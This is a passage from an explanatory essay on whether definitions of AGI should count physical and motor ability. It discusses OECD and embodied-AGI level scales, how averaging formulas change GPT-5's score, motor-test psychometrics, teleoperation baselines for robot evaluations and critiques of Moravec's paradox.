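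The top levels of the manipulation scale have little evidence behind them. Its author found 11 benchmark tasks that covered the lower levels and none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively, so no standard test could show that a robot had reached level 4. The experts who rated robotic intelligence combined published research with workshops and interviews, so their rating is closer to an informed consensus than to a measurement.

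The OECD experts rated language at level 3 and manipulation at level 2, but a step between levels need not be the same size on both scales. The experts built each scale around the history of its own field, with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top, and they acknowledge that this helps explain why every rating came out at 2 or 3. They also rated different machines, using large language models for language and industrial arms for manipulation, so the nine ratings describe the state of the technology rather than the abilities of any one system.

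The OECD's scales also don't separate mental and physical ability as cleanly as their names suggest. The scale for metacognition and critical thinking uses several robots as examples, including one that has to make cold leek soup for lactose-intolerant guests. The ability being tested is whether the robot knows if it can adapt the recipe and how long the job will take. The scale for robotic intelligence requires a level 5 robot to refuse tasks that conflict with legal or moral guidelines, which has little to do with physical ability.

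Separate ratings are still useful for identifying which work a technology affects. A later OECD paper (2026) that maps the indicators to occupations finds that the kind of AI most likely to affect a job varies: for some jobs it is software that handles language and reasoning, and for others it is robots and systems that interpret images. A single verdict on AGI could not show that difference.

### Five levels of embodied AGI

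In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) set aside the question of whether AGI needs a body. They define their own goal, embodied AGI, as embodied AI that interacts as people do and performs diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world with human-level proficiency. They propose five levels, modeled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot can do | Comparison with driving |
|---|---|---|
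| L1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping, even in unfamiliar surroundings | Speed control |
| L2 | Break an instruction into steps it already knows, such as grasping and then cutting | Parking |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, though not reliably when a task is entirely new | Complex driving while a person monitors |
| L4 | A broad range of unfamiliar tasks | Most driving, with minimal human intervention |
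| L5 | A wide range of people's daily needs | All driving, with no human intervention |

Wang and Sun judge robots on which kinds of information they can process, how humanlike their cognition is, how quickly they respond, and how well they generalise. By these criteria, they placed the systems of early 2025 between L1 and L2. GraspVLA could grasp objects under changing light and against changing backgrounds but could do nothing else. Helix, from the robotics company Figure, approached L2 because it could break a complex instruction into parts and carry them out, sometimes with two robots working together. Wang and Sun thought π0.5, the household system trained partly on web material, coped better with new places than with new kinds of task.

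They attributed the gap to L3 partly to the models' design. Most robot policies took in images and text but not sound or touch, and had to process a whole instruction before acting. The models also had to be small enough to respond in real time. π0.5, for example, had fewer than 5 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

This scale also measures more than physical ability. L5 requires self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships, so a robot that could repair any boiler would not reach it without a sense of its own identity. Each group defined its own steps, so the similarity between the OECD's level 2 and Wang and Sun's placement between L1 and L2 does not show that they agree. Both judgements also predate the robots of 2026.

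### What a physical zero does to the 57%

Another way to include physical ability is to add it to an existing total. GPT-5's 57% is the average of ten equally weighted domain scores. If an examiner adds k new domains of equal weight, and the system scores zero in all of them, the new total is:

New score = old score × 10 / (10 + k)

Adding two domains, one for motor and one for tactile ability, and giving GPT-5 zero on both lowers its score from 57% to 47.5% (57 × 10/12). Adding zeros for all five of CHC theory's sensory and physical abilities, which include smell and speed of movement, lowers it to 38%.

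| Domains in the average | GPT-5 | A system with full marks in the ten cognitive domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cognitive | 57% | 100% |
| Plus motor and tactile | 47.5% | 83% |
| Plus all five sensory and physical | 38% | 67% |

The calculation shows how weighting affects the score but measures nothing new about GPT-5. The zeros are assumptions, since nobody in these comparisons gave the model a robot or asked it to interpret recorded touch. The five-domain version also counts some skills twice, because the speed domain already includes reaction times and moving a virtual mouse. The result also changes by almost ten points depending on how many physical domains one chooses to include.

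GPT-5 falls short of AGI in every row, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%. The extra domains would change the verdict only for a system with full marks in the other ten. Oddly, a robot with human-level scores in all five physical domains and zero in the cognitive ones would average 33%, which is more than GPT-4's 27%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because it lets excellence in one domain make up for total failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues half agree. They compare a mind to an engine that its weakest part holds back, yet they add up the parts. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

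Score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The domain scores are s₁ to sₙ, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. For two scores of 100 and 25, the results are 62.5 at p = 1, 50 at p = 0 and 40 at p = −1. The final score is the average of the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

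Fourati starts with a score of 58% for GPT-5, an earlier version of the 57% figure. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, its harmonic mean is zero and its final score is 24%. Most of the drop from 58% to 24% comes from its zero for storing new memories. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula working, and estimates that raising the memory score to 30% would improve the final score substantially.

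The same method heavily penalizes a system without a body. A system with full marks in ten cognitive domains and zero in motor and tactile ability would have an ordinary average of 83%, a geometric mean of 10% and a harmonic mean of almost zero. Its final score would be about 31%. These figures depend partly on the tiny number used in place of zero. If that number were a thousandth instead of a millionth, the geometric mean would be 32%.

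Fourati justifies this severity by arguing that a general intelligence needs every essential ability. But people disagree about whether touch and movement are essential, and an averaging formula cannot settle that. Because the total can be 83% or 31% depending on the formula, an examiner would tell readers more by excluding physical results from the total and reporting them beside it.

### Two forecasts, one with a robot

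Comparing two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, seems to show what a physical requirement adds. In one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), forecasters estimate when one unified software system will meet criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. One criterion is passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for conversation programs.

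The companion question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires general robotic capabilities, which the system must show by assembling a model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, according to the blog Forecasting AI Futures. This tests dexterity and the ability to follow a long plan, but it is a narrow sample of physical skill, since a robot could build the car and still be unable to cook in a stranger's kitchen.

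On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The difference of about four years doesn't measure only the time robots need to catch up, because other criteria differ too. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction-market site, the general system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine and participants can send images and audio. Its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", so they can be much harder than those a typical graduate finds easy.

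Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The small market on Manifold at one point showed an expected year of 2036 under the same criteria. That differs from the Metaculus date by about as much as the two Metaculus questions differ from each other. Part of the difference may arise because an expected year is a mean, which a few very late guesses can raise. Metaculus could isolate the effect of the physical requirement by running the general question twice, once with the model car and once without it.

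### Claims of arrival and the wording of contracts

Physical ability has played little part in the best-known claims that AGI has arrived. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss many topics, do many tasks, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough. Because they disagreed about reliability, giving the models physical abilities would not have resolved the dispute.

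The arguments of September 2026 were similar. In Forrester's account, Marcus's reply to Jensen Huang was about the lack of evidence and of a definition, not the lack of a body. Greg Brockman describes AGI as intellectual work on a computer, which doesn't require a body, so critics who accept his description have to find fault with the results on intellectual tasks. Critics who reject it could point to physical work, but they would then be disputing the meaning of "AGI" rather than what GPT-6 Astra can do.

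The $100 billion profit threshold for AGI in OpenAI's reported 2023 contract with Microsoft does not depend on physical ability either. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Companies that care about physical work could specify it more precisely in a contract by naming a task, a success rate and an examiner, without using the term AGI.

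### One word for two results

Separate scores may make little difference to people who see only the headline. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on AGI as a research goal, describe an "Illusion of Consensus", in which a shared term gives the false impression that people agree about a goal. A company could publish a high cognitive score and a low physical one and announce AGI, and a minister could then assume that robots will soon staff the country's care homes. Extra labels such as "embodied AGI" and "Physical AGI" might add to the confusion because they also include the term "AGI".

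Supporters of levels can point to self-driving cars, where numbered levels gave engineers and regulators a common vocabulary. Morris and colleagues cite this as a reason to define levels for AGI. But everyday language is still less precise than the scale. In his 2022 letter to Musk, Marcus had to write "(truly) self-driving cars" to make clear which kind he meant.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose a more drastic remedy, that the field stop treating AGI as its main goal and pursue several specific goals instead. They don't think researchers should hide their disagreements behind a compromise definition, though they credit Morris and colleagues with discussing such disagreements openly. They compare AGI to privacy and fairness, whose meanings people dispute because they hold different values. Their remedy suits physical ability well, because a claim such as "unloads an unfamiliar dishwasher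 as reliably as an adult" can be tested without deciding whether the machine is AGI. But companies could still use the word, and one with a strong cognitive score would have good reason to do so.

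## Whether motor control belongs to the mind or to the machine

A separate physical score would leave open what it measures. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skill because they wanted to test the mind and not its equipment, but that justifies leaving it out only if motor skill belongs to the equipment.

Hernández-Orallo (2016) argues in *AI Evaluation* that researchers should test specialised systems on their set tasks and general systems on their abilities, including what they can learn to do. For robots, he considers how a system controls its sensors and actuators to be AI's concern, but not how strong they are. A gripper's maximum force depends on its motor, while its control policy determines how hard it squeezes a ripe tomato and when it tightens its grip because the tomato has started to slide.

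Someone could accept the distinction between a robot's control and its body and still leave motor control out of a test for AGI, because control can require little intelligence. A thermostat, for example, controls a boiler. The case for including motor control therefore needs evidence about whether skilled movement draws on the same abilities as thinking, and whether a test can separate a robot's control from its body.

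### How strongly motor tests relate to general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor behind this pattern general intelligence, or g. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* defines g as the variation that mental tests have in common. In a factor analysis of varied tests, g is usually the first factor, which explains more of the differences in scores than any other. A test's loading on g is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the differences in that test's scores that g accounts for. If the loading is 0.5, g accounts for a quarter of the differences.

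The General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service developed to match people with jobs, includes mental and motor tests. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives a loading for each of the battery's nine scales.

| Scale | Loading on the first factor | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| General learning ability | 0.89 | 79% |
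| Numerical | 0.84 | 70% |
| Form perception | 0.81 | 66% |
| Clerical perception | 0.79 | 63% |
| Verbal | 0.78 | 61% |
| Spatial | 0.71 | 50% |
| Motor coordination | 0.60 | 36% |
| Finger dexterity | 0.57 | 33% |
| Manual dexterity | 0.50 | 25% |

The three motor scales have the lowest g loadings, but these are not low compared with those of mental tests, which usually range from about 0.1 to 0.9 and average about 0.6. By this measure, a finger dexterity test is about as closely related to g as an ordinary mental test is.

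The table probably makes the motor scales look somewhat closer to g than they are. The first factor came from all nine scales, so the motor tests helped define the factor they were then compared with. These tests are also timed, so some of the overlap may reflect a willingness to work fast.

Researchers at a US Air Force laboratory found a stronger link. *The Correlation of Cognitive and Psychomotor Tests* (Ree and Carretta, 1992) rated how strongly each kind of test reflected g, with an average of 0.76 for psychomotor tests and 0.87 for aptitude tests. It also reported a correlation of 0.73 between psychomotor tests and g after statistical corrections. Such corrections usually allow for measurement error and for the armed forces having already turned away low scorers, and they can raise a correlation a good deal. The result suggests that the two kinds of test overlap heavily in people, though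 the uncorrected correlation was probably lower.

Other results suggest that mental and motor ability are more separate. When psychologists gave 429 military recruits cognitive and psychomotor tests, their analysis produced a general cognitive factor and another that combined psychomotor ability with technical knowledge. Across four datasets covering 22,525 people, mental test scores had corrected correlations of 0.16 to 0.19 with how well people shot on a firing range. A correlation of 0.19 explains less than 4% of the variance in shooting performance.

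A 1988 theory by the psychologist Phillip Ackerman could explain some of this variety. He proposed that people learning a new skill first rely on general ability to understand the instructions and find a strategy. As practice makes the task routine, differences between people depend more on how quickly they perceive things and eventually on psychomotor ability. On this account, a ten-minute test with unfamiliar pegs would measure people while they were still working out what to do, whereas a firing-range test might measure many of them after weeks of training. If Ackerman is right, learning a movement takes more general intelligence than repeating it, and a test of general ability should use movements that the system has not practised.

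The evidence on touch is thinner. Studies that combine several tests of sensory discrimination, such as telling two similar stimuli apart, have found correlations with general intelligence of 0.61 to 0.95, but the combined scores do not show how much touch contributes. Researchers working with CHC theory have also given little attention to motor ability, although John Carroll's 1993 survey gave *Psychomotor Abilities* a chapter of their own alongside reasoning, memory and perception.

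These correlations count against the idea that motor skill is only hardware. Most adults have similar hands, so differences in dexterity scores come largely from how people use them, and those differences correlate with differences in reasoning. But the correlations can't be used to decide what to require of a machine, because they describe how abilities vary together among people, who have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. A machine can have one ability entirely without the other.

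### Whether a skill is a kind of knowledge

The sentence about actuators also relies on an old picture in which the mind decides and the body carries out the decision. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked this picture in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He distinguished knowing that something is true, such as that bishops move diagonally, from knowing how to do something, such as play chess. A boy might recite every rule and play badly, or play well without being able to state the rules.

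Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, thought an action is intelligent because the person first considers a truth about how to do it and then applies it. Ryle replied that considering a truth is itself something people can do well, or do badly by picking one that does not fit the situation. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody would ever get started. He therefore located intelligence in the way a person acts. One of his examples was a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose. Ryle held that the audience admires the tumbling itself, not a second, hidden performance in the clown's head.

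In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the intellectualists, arguing that knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride. Part of their case came from grammar. "She knows how to ride" has the same form as "she knows where to find the milk", and knowing where to find the milk means knowing a fact. They answered Ryle's regress by pointing out that people use facts without stopping to consider them. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that this opens the door, even if she is thinking about something else.

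An obvious difficulty for this account is that a man who has never ridden a bicycle can watch his daughter ride and know that her way of riding is a way for him to ride too, yet he would still fall off. Stanley and Williamson reply that the rider must think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", which the father lacks. Critics object that this phrase merely relabels the ability that the theory was supposed to explain. Stanley and Williamson accept that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, and give the example of a pianist who loses both arms and still knows how to play.

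Stanley later worked with the neurologist John Krakauer on evidence from the brain. Their 2013 article *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* divides a motor skill into two parts. The first is knowledge of what to do to start an activity and keep it going, which a teacher can often improve with verbal instruction. The second is motor acuity, the precision and smoothness that come with practice, which they do not regard as knowledge.

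Stanley and Krakauer were responding to the case of Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., who could not form lasting memories of events after brain surgery. He learned to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over several days without remembering the earlier sessions. Many scientists concluded that motor skill needs no knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer point out that the experimenters had to tell him each time what to do, so he had the relevant facts while he was tracing. On their account, only his acuity carried over from one day to the next.

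A critic can reply that Molaison had learned more than how to keep his hand steady. A mirror reverses the link between what the eye sees and what the hand must do, and he became better at handling that reversal without being able to say what he had learned. The philosopher Ellen Fridland objects more broadly that fine control is itself intelligent, because skilled people adjust it to what they are trying to achieve. For example, a pianist in an echoing hall shortens her notes by adjusting how each finger moves.

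The dispute matters for a test of machines because robots often have one part of a skill and lack the other. An industrial arm can repeat a movement to within a fraction of a millimetre, far more consistently than a person, so it already has much of what Stanley and Krakauer call acuity. Robots more often lack the ability to notice that a lid is cross-threaded and back it off before trying again. All the philosophers in this debate would place at least that ability in the mind, though they disagree about whether it consists of knowledge of facts.

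### What paralysis shows

Supporters of a cognitive-only definition have a simpler argument that does not depend on the theory of knowledge. A person paralyzed from the neck down by a spinal injury can still reason, learn and plan as before. If that person has general intelligence, then general intelligence cannot require movement.

The argument shows that general intelligence does not require the ability to move, and any definition that required it would wrongly exclude her. But it does not show that controlling movement takes no intelligence. Brain damage sometimes destroys a person's ability to do arithmetic, a condition called acalculia, while leaving much of their other reasoning intact. Nobody concludes from this that arithmetic takes no intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics a tenth of their score.

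The argument also overlooks what the woman has lost. A spinal injury damages the path between the brain and the muscles. In 2012 the neurologist Leigh Hochberg and his colleagues reported that a woman paralysed by a brainstem stroke had moved a robotic arm through an implant that recorded her brain activity. She used it to lift a bottle of coffee and drink from it. The arm was slow and often missed, but she could still direct a reach years after she had last moved her own arm. A robot with a good motor and a bad policy has the opposite problem, since its arm works but it can't direct the arm well.

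Other injuries impair control but spare the muscles. Some strokes cause apraxia. A patient with apraxia may be able to grip firmly and explain what scissors are for, yet be unable to make the movements needed to cut paper. Doctors treat apraxia as a disorder of the brain, and it would be odd to describe it as a fault in the patient's hands.

A language model without a robot is therefore a poor match for a paralysed person, who has motor skill but lacks a body that responds to it. The model also lacks a body, and engineers would have to connect it to a robot to find out whether it had the skill.

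*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could use a small wheeled robot to help deliver butter around an office. The models gave the robot simple commands, such as driving a set distance or going to a point on a map, so fine motor control hardly mattered. Three people who had not seen the building's layout then operated the same robot with the same commands through a web page. The people completed 95% of the tasks on average, and the best model completed 40%. A version of Google's Gemini with extra training in reasoning about physical situations completed 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models fell well short even with a working robot, largely because they planned routes through walls or left before anyone had taken the butter. Those models date from 2025, but the experiment's design shows how to avoid mistaking a robot's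 limitations for a model's.

### A person and a policy in control of the same robot

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, allows the same comparison for tasks that need dexterity. An examiner has people do a task with their own hands, then by controlling the robot, and finally has the robot's policy do it alone. The robot's body is the same in the last two conditions, so a difference between their results comes from control. A difference between the first two comes from the robot's body and from the interface, meaning the gloves, levers or screens through which the person works.

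Suppose people make drinkable coffee in 100 of 100 attempts with their own hands. An operator controlling the robot succeeds in 95, and the robot's policy alone succeeds in 60. Of the policy's 40 failures, 5 can be attributed to the hardware and interface and 35 to control. Under a definition of AGI that left out only hardware, the 35 control failures would count against the system and the other 5 would not. One way to apply this definition is to divide the policy's result by the operator's, which gives a score of 63%.

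PhAIL, a public leaderboard for robot policies run by the company Positronic Robotics, published a comparison of this kind. A robot arm had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one box to another. The table shows the launch figures, in which π0.5, the household system, was the best policy.

| Who moved the items | Items per hour | Items completed in the time allowed |
|---|---|---|
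| A person with bare hands | 1,331 | 100% |
| A person operating the robot | 330 | 100% |
| The best policy | 64 | 48.5% |

The 51.5-point gap in completion comes entirely from control, because the operator moved every item with the same arm and gripper. For speed, however, the hardware matters. Working through the robot made people about four times slower, and the policy was about five times slower again, so the body and interface account for nearly half of the total slowdown. In a later analysis that also counts failures as lost time, *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports 10.5 seconds per item for the operator and about 77 for the best policies. An examiner who wants to make allowances for hardware has to decide which of these gaps to apply them to.

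The comparison also assumes that the operator gets the best possible performance from the robot, which is often false. Most operators cannot feel what the robot touches. Some systems push back against the operator's hand when the robot meets resistance, but they do not convey where on the fingertip the contact is. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, compare this with working under a local anaesthetic. People with numb fingertips grip much harder than they need to, drop things more often and watch their hands to make up for the lost feeling.

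Kota and colleagues fitted their teleoperation system with a touch display from Fluid Reality. Its 32 small domes inflate under the operator's fingertip to reproduce the pattern of contact on the robot's finger. Twelve people used the system to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart without looking, and ten used it to roll a peg. The researchers first strapped each participant's own finger to the end of the robot to see how people would move naturally within its range. With the full display, people overshot the buttons less and rolled the peg in fewer strokes than with coarser feedback or none, and they moved more as they had with the bare finger.

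The robot's motors were the same throughout, so anyone scoring the robot without the display would have blamed it for failures caused by the operator's missing sense of touch. Kota and colleagues also trained the π0.5 software on recordings from the operators, and it succeeded 92% of the time if the operators had used the display and 63% if they had not. Their device moved in only two directions, so the size of the effect may differ for a full robot hand.

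The interface can matter even more than the sense of touch. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, had operators use a five-fingered robot hand for seven tasks, including changing a light bulb and turning a screwdriver. The usual method, which copies the operator's finger positions onto the robot's fingers, succeeded in 5.7% of attempts, and two other methods never succeeded. The researchers then added a controller, trained in simulation, that takes the operator's intended positions for the fingers and the object and works out the contacts. With the same hand, the success rate rose to 75%.

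If the coffee examiner had used an operator with the copying method and got 6 cups from 100 attempts, the calculation would have attributed 94 failures to the hardware and interface and minus 54 to control. The operator's score is best read as a minimum for what the body can do. If an operator succeeds 95 times, the robot is capable of at least 95 successes, but an operator's failures show little because somebody with a better interface might succeed.

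A further difficulty is that Li and colleagues' controller does part of the work of the operator's own nervous system. The person chooses where the screwdriver should go, and software controls how the fingers pass it from one grip to the next. The 75% they report is a joint result of a human mind and a trained policy. In *SAPS* (2026), thirteen people shared control of a real robot with a policy in three different arrangements, and each arrangement succeeded more often than people alone or the policy alone. Examiners who use a teleoperator as the human baseline therefore need to report how much the software is helping.

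Policies can come close to operators on narrow tasks. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator controlling a humanoid robot put a bottle into a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two policies trained on those 96 successes did it alone in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts. The gap of one to six points is too small to interpret with only 20 attempts per policy, since a policy that succeeds in 18 of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

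### What a fair physical test would need

A fair test would need a human baseline for each task, measured both with bare hands and through the robot, and would report time as well as success. The operators should have the best interface available, including touch. The people who run the trials should not know which policy is controlling the robot, because they lay out the objects and may unconsciously make the task easier for the policy they favour. In Arkhangelskiy's trials, software chose the next policy at random and the people running them did not know which it was.

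The test would also need several robots. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) shows why.

*Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* reports that a policy for inserting a pipe succeeded 93.3% of the time on the arm that had supplied its training recordings, but only once in ten attempts on a second arm of the same make and model. Ten attempts are few, but the drop is too large to be chance, and small differences in calibration and setup probably caused it. A person who borrows a neighbour's hammer adjusts within a few swings. A policy that works on only one arm has learned the quirks of that arm along with the task, and a test on a single robot cannot show how much of its success depends on those quirks.

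The settings should be new to the system as well. All four kinds of object in the PhAIL trials had appeared in the training recordings, yet moving the camera or the box to the other side of the workspace lowered one model's completion rate by 22 points, more than the gap between the best two models. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) warns that researchers often don't report details such as lighting, camera position and task-specific tuning, and that these choices can inflate success rates. Hernández-Orallo notes that research teams often choose the problems they test their own methods on, so a reported average can reflect the best case. Psychologists keep their test questions secret, and robot examiners could keep their test kitchens secret too.

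The most common weakness is too few trials. Arkhangelskiy found that 13 recent papers on robot policies typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and that none gave a margin of error. He calculates that estimating a single success rate to within five points takes about 380 trials, and that reliably detecting a five-point difference between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials. In the coffee example, with 100 attempts each, the policy's true success rate could be between about 50% and 69% and the operator's between 89% and 98%, so the 5 points attributed to the hardware could be anywhere from 2 to 11.

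Cheaper robots would help, and *ArmnetBench v0.1* describes low-cost, largely 3D-printed arms that run trials side by side. But a coffee test in real homes would still be slow. At 380 attempts on each of five robots and ten minutes per cup, the policy's trials would take about 317 hours, or eight working weeks, not counting the cups human operators would make for comparison.

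## Moravec's paradox: what it claims and whether it holds

Machines became good at algebra long before they could wash dishes. Researchers usually call this gap Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, and people on both sides of the dispute about AGI appeal to it. Some want the definition of AGI to include physical ability because it is the hard part. Others leave it out partly because it lags. Both arguments rely on a claim about which tasks are hard for machines, and both need a further step to get from that claim to a definition.

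### Moravec's argument

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) and argues against it.

Moravec was generalising from what he had seen in laboratories. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalls that in the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at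 grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

Moravec explained the paradox by the age of each ability. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and those who did it badly tended not to survive, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do it efficiently. We now see and move without conscious effort, and because every person and most animals can do the same, nobody admires it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it clumsily. It therefore feels difficult, and people who do it well stand out. Moravec concluded that we mistake our own clumsiness for the difficulty of the task. On his account, it should be easier to build a machine that matches people at chess, which they play rather poorly, than one that matches them at crossing a rocky beach, which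 they do superbly.

The argument explains how a difficult task can feel easy, but it does not show that every task that feels easy is difficult. Blinking when something comes near the eye is automatic, effortless and evolved long ago, yet a cheap sensor and a small motor can do the same job. Millions of years of evolution make an ability hard to copy only if the task left a lot of room for improvement.

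Moravec's claim was also narrower than the slogan that hard things are easy for computers. In 1991 he put machines level with people only in "very narrow areas of rational thought" such as chess and proving theorems. He grouped common sense with perception and movement, where he judged the average computer to be a million times less capable than a person. As an example of missing common sense, he described a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Language models have since learned enough common sense from text to avoid that mistake. So machines acquired much of what Moravec considered difficult for them without first learning to see and move.

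### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky came to a similar view after a similar disappointment. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he describes a robot that he and Seymour Papert started in the late 1960s to build with children's blocks. It needed hundreds of small programs for moving, seeing and grasping, and more to check that each movement had worked. One problem was to stop the robot from taking its next block from the tower it was building. A child seems to know not to do this, but the programmers had to work out a rule, and they could not find one by asking themselves how they avoided the mistake.

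Minsky's explanation is that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". He adds that we notice simple processes that work badly more than complicated ones that work perfectly, so we cannot trust our casual judgement about which abilities are simple.

Minsky's explanation does not depend on evolution. Fluent adults read without noticing how, although writing is only a few thousand years old and natural selection has had little time to refine the skill. If older abilities are harder to build, reading should be about as easy for machines as chess, but if abilities are harder to build when people can't explain how they do them, reading should be closer to walking. Programmers struggled for decades to write rules for understanding ordinary text, which fits Minsky's explanation better, though a defender of Moravec could say that reading relies on older abilities for seeing and recognising speech.

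Minsky's explanation also stops applying sooner, because it concerns programmers who have to write down how to do something. Once a machine can learn from examples, nobody has to explain the skill, so our ignorance of how we do it no longer matters much. GPT-5 got its full marks for reading and writing through that kind of learning.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec tried to measure how much computing sight and movement require. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and robot-vision programs did some of the same work. As Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina reports about a million edges and movements in each image and gets through about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore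 takes:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so on the assumption that the rest of it works about as hard for its size, matching the whole brain takes:

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second

AI researchers in the 1970s and most of the 1980s used computers that ran about a million instructions a second. Such a computer would have needed about 17 minutes to do what the retina does in one second.

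The total depends heavily on the method of scaling. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s he got 1 trillion by counting the brain's switching operations. For the 1988 book he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. In 1998 he put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by that ratio of 1,000 would bring the total back to 1 trillion.

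*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates a similar range from the connections between neurons. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, each firing 1 to 100 times a second, which gives 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations per second. That is comparable to the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that companies use to train and run AI models.

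A lack of computing power is only part of the reason robots can't yet handle a kitchen as well as people do. Developers do keep robot policies small so that they respond in time, but Erdil thinks the main reason is that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks, because today's leading AI systems already use more computing power and far more data than the brain does. Still, Moravec reports that when robots' computers went from 1 million to 100 million instructions per second in the 1990s, robots began to do things they couldn't do before, such as driving long distances at speed.

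In 1991, Moravec used these figures to forecast that the first general-purpose robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and thought that with the right software they might clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. He expected machines with most human abilities, including reasoning about their surroundings, only in the 2030s. He was too optimistic about household robots, and he did not foresee that machines would discuss cooking fluently before they could cook.

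### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says nobody has tested it, though many researchers repeat it as fact. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the ratings against each other. But there is no obvious list of all tasks to sample from, and he thinks AI researchers consider only the tasks they find interesting.

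Football makes a good research problem because it is easy for people and hard for AI. Searching the web makes a good product because the reverse is true. Programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, without writing papers about them. There is little progress to discuss on problems that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered ancient script.

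Suppose there are exactly 100 tasks, with 25 of each kind. Write a for the number that are easy for both, d for the number that are hard for both, and b and c for the two mixed groups. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is:

Correlation = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With 25 tasks in every group, the numerator is 625 − 625, so the correlation is zero, and whether a task is hard for people doesn't help predict whether it is hard for AI. If we leave out the 50 tasks that nobody discusses, a and d become zero and the correlation becomes −625/625, or −1. Every remaining task is hard for people and easy for AI, or the reverse, although the tasks themselves have not changed.

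| Tasks considered | Easy for both | Hard for both | Easy for people, hard for AI | Hard for people, easy for AI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Matching tasks left out | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | −1 |
| One in five matching tasks kept | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | −0.67 |
| A different 100 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | +0.6 |
| The different 100, matching tasks left out | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −1 |
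| The different 100, one in ten matching tasks kept | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | −0.43 |

The lower half of the table is stronger evidence against the paradox. Most tasks there that are hard for people are also hard for AI, yet someone who looked only at the interesting tasks would still see a perfect negative correlation. Even ignoring only most of the matching tasks is enough to turn a correlation of +0.6 negative.

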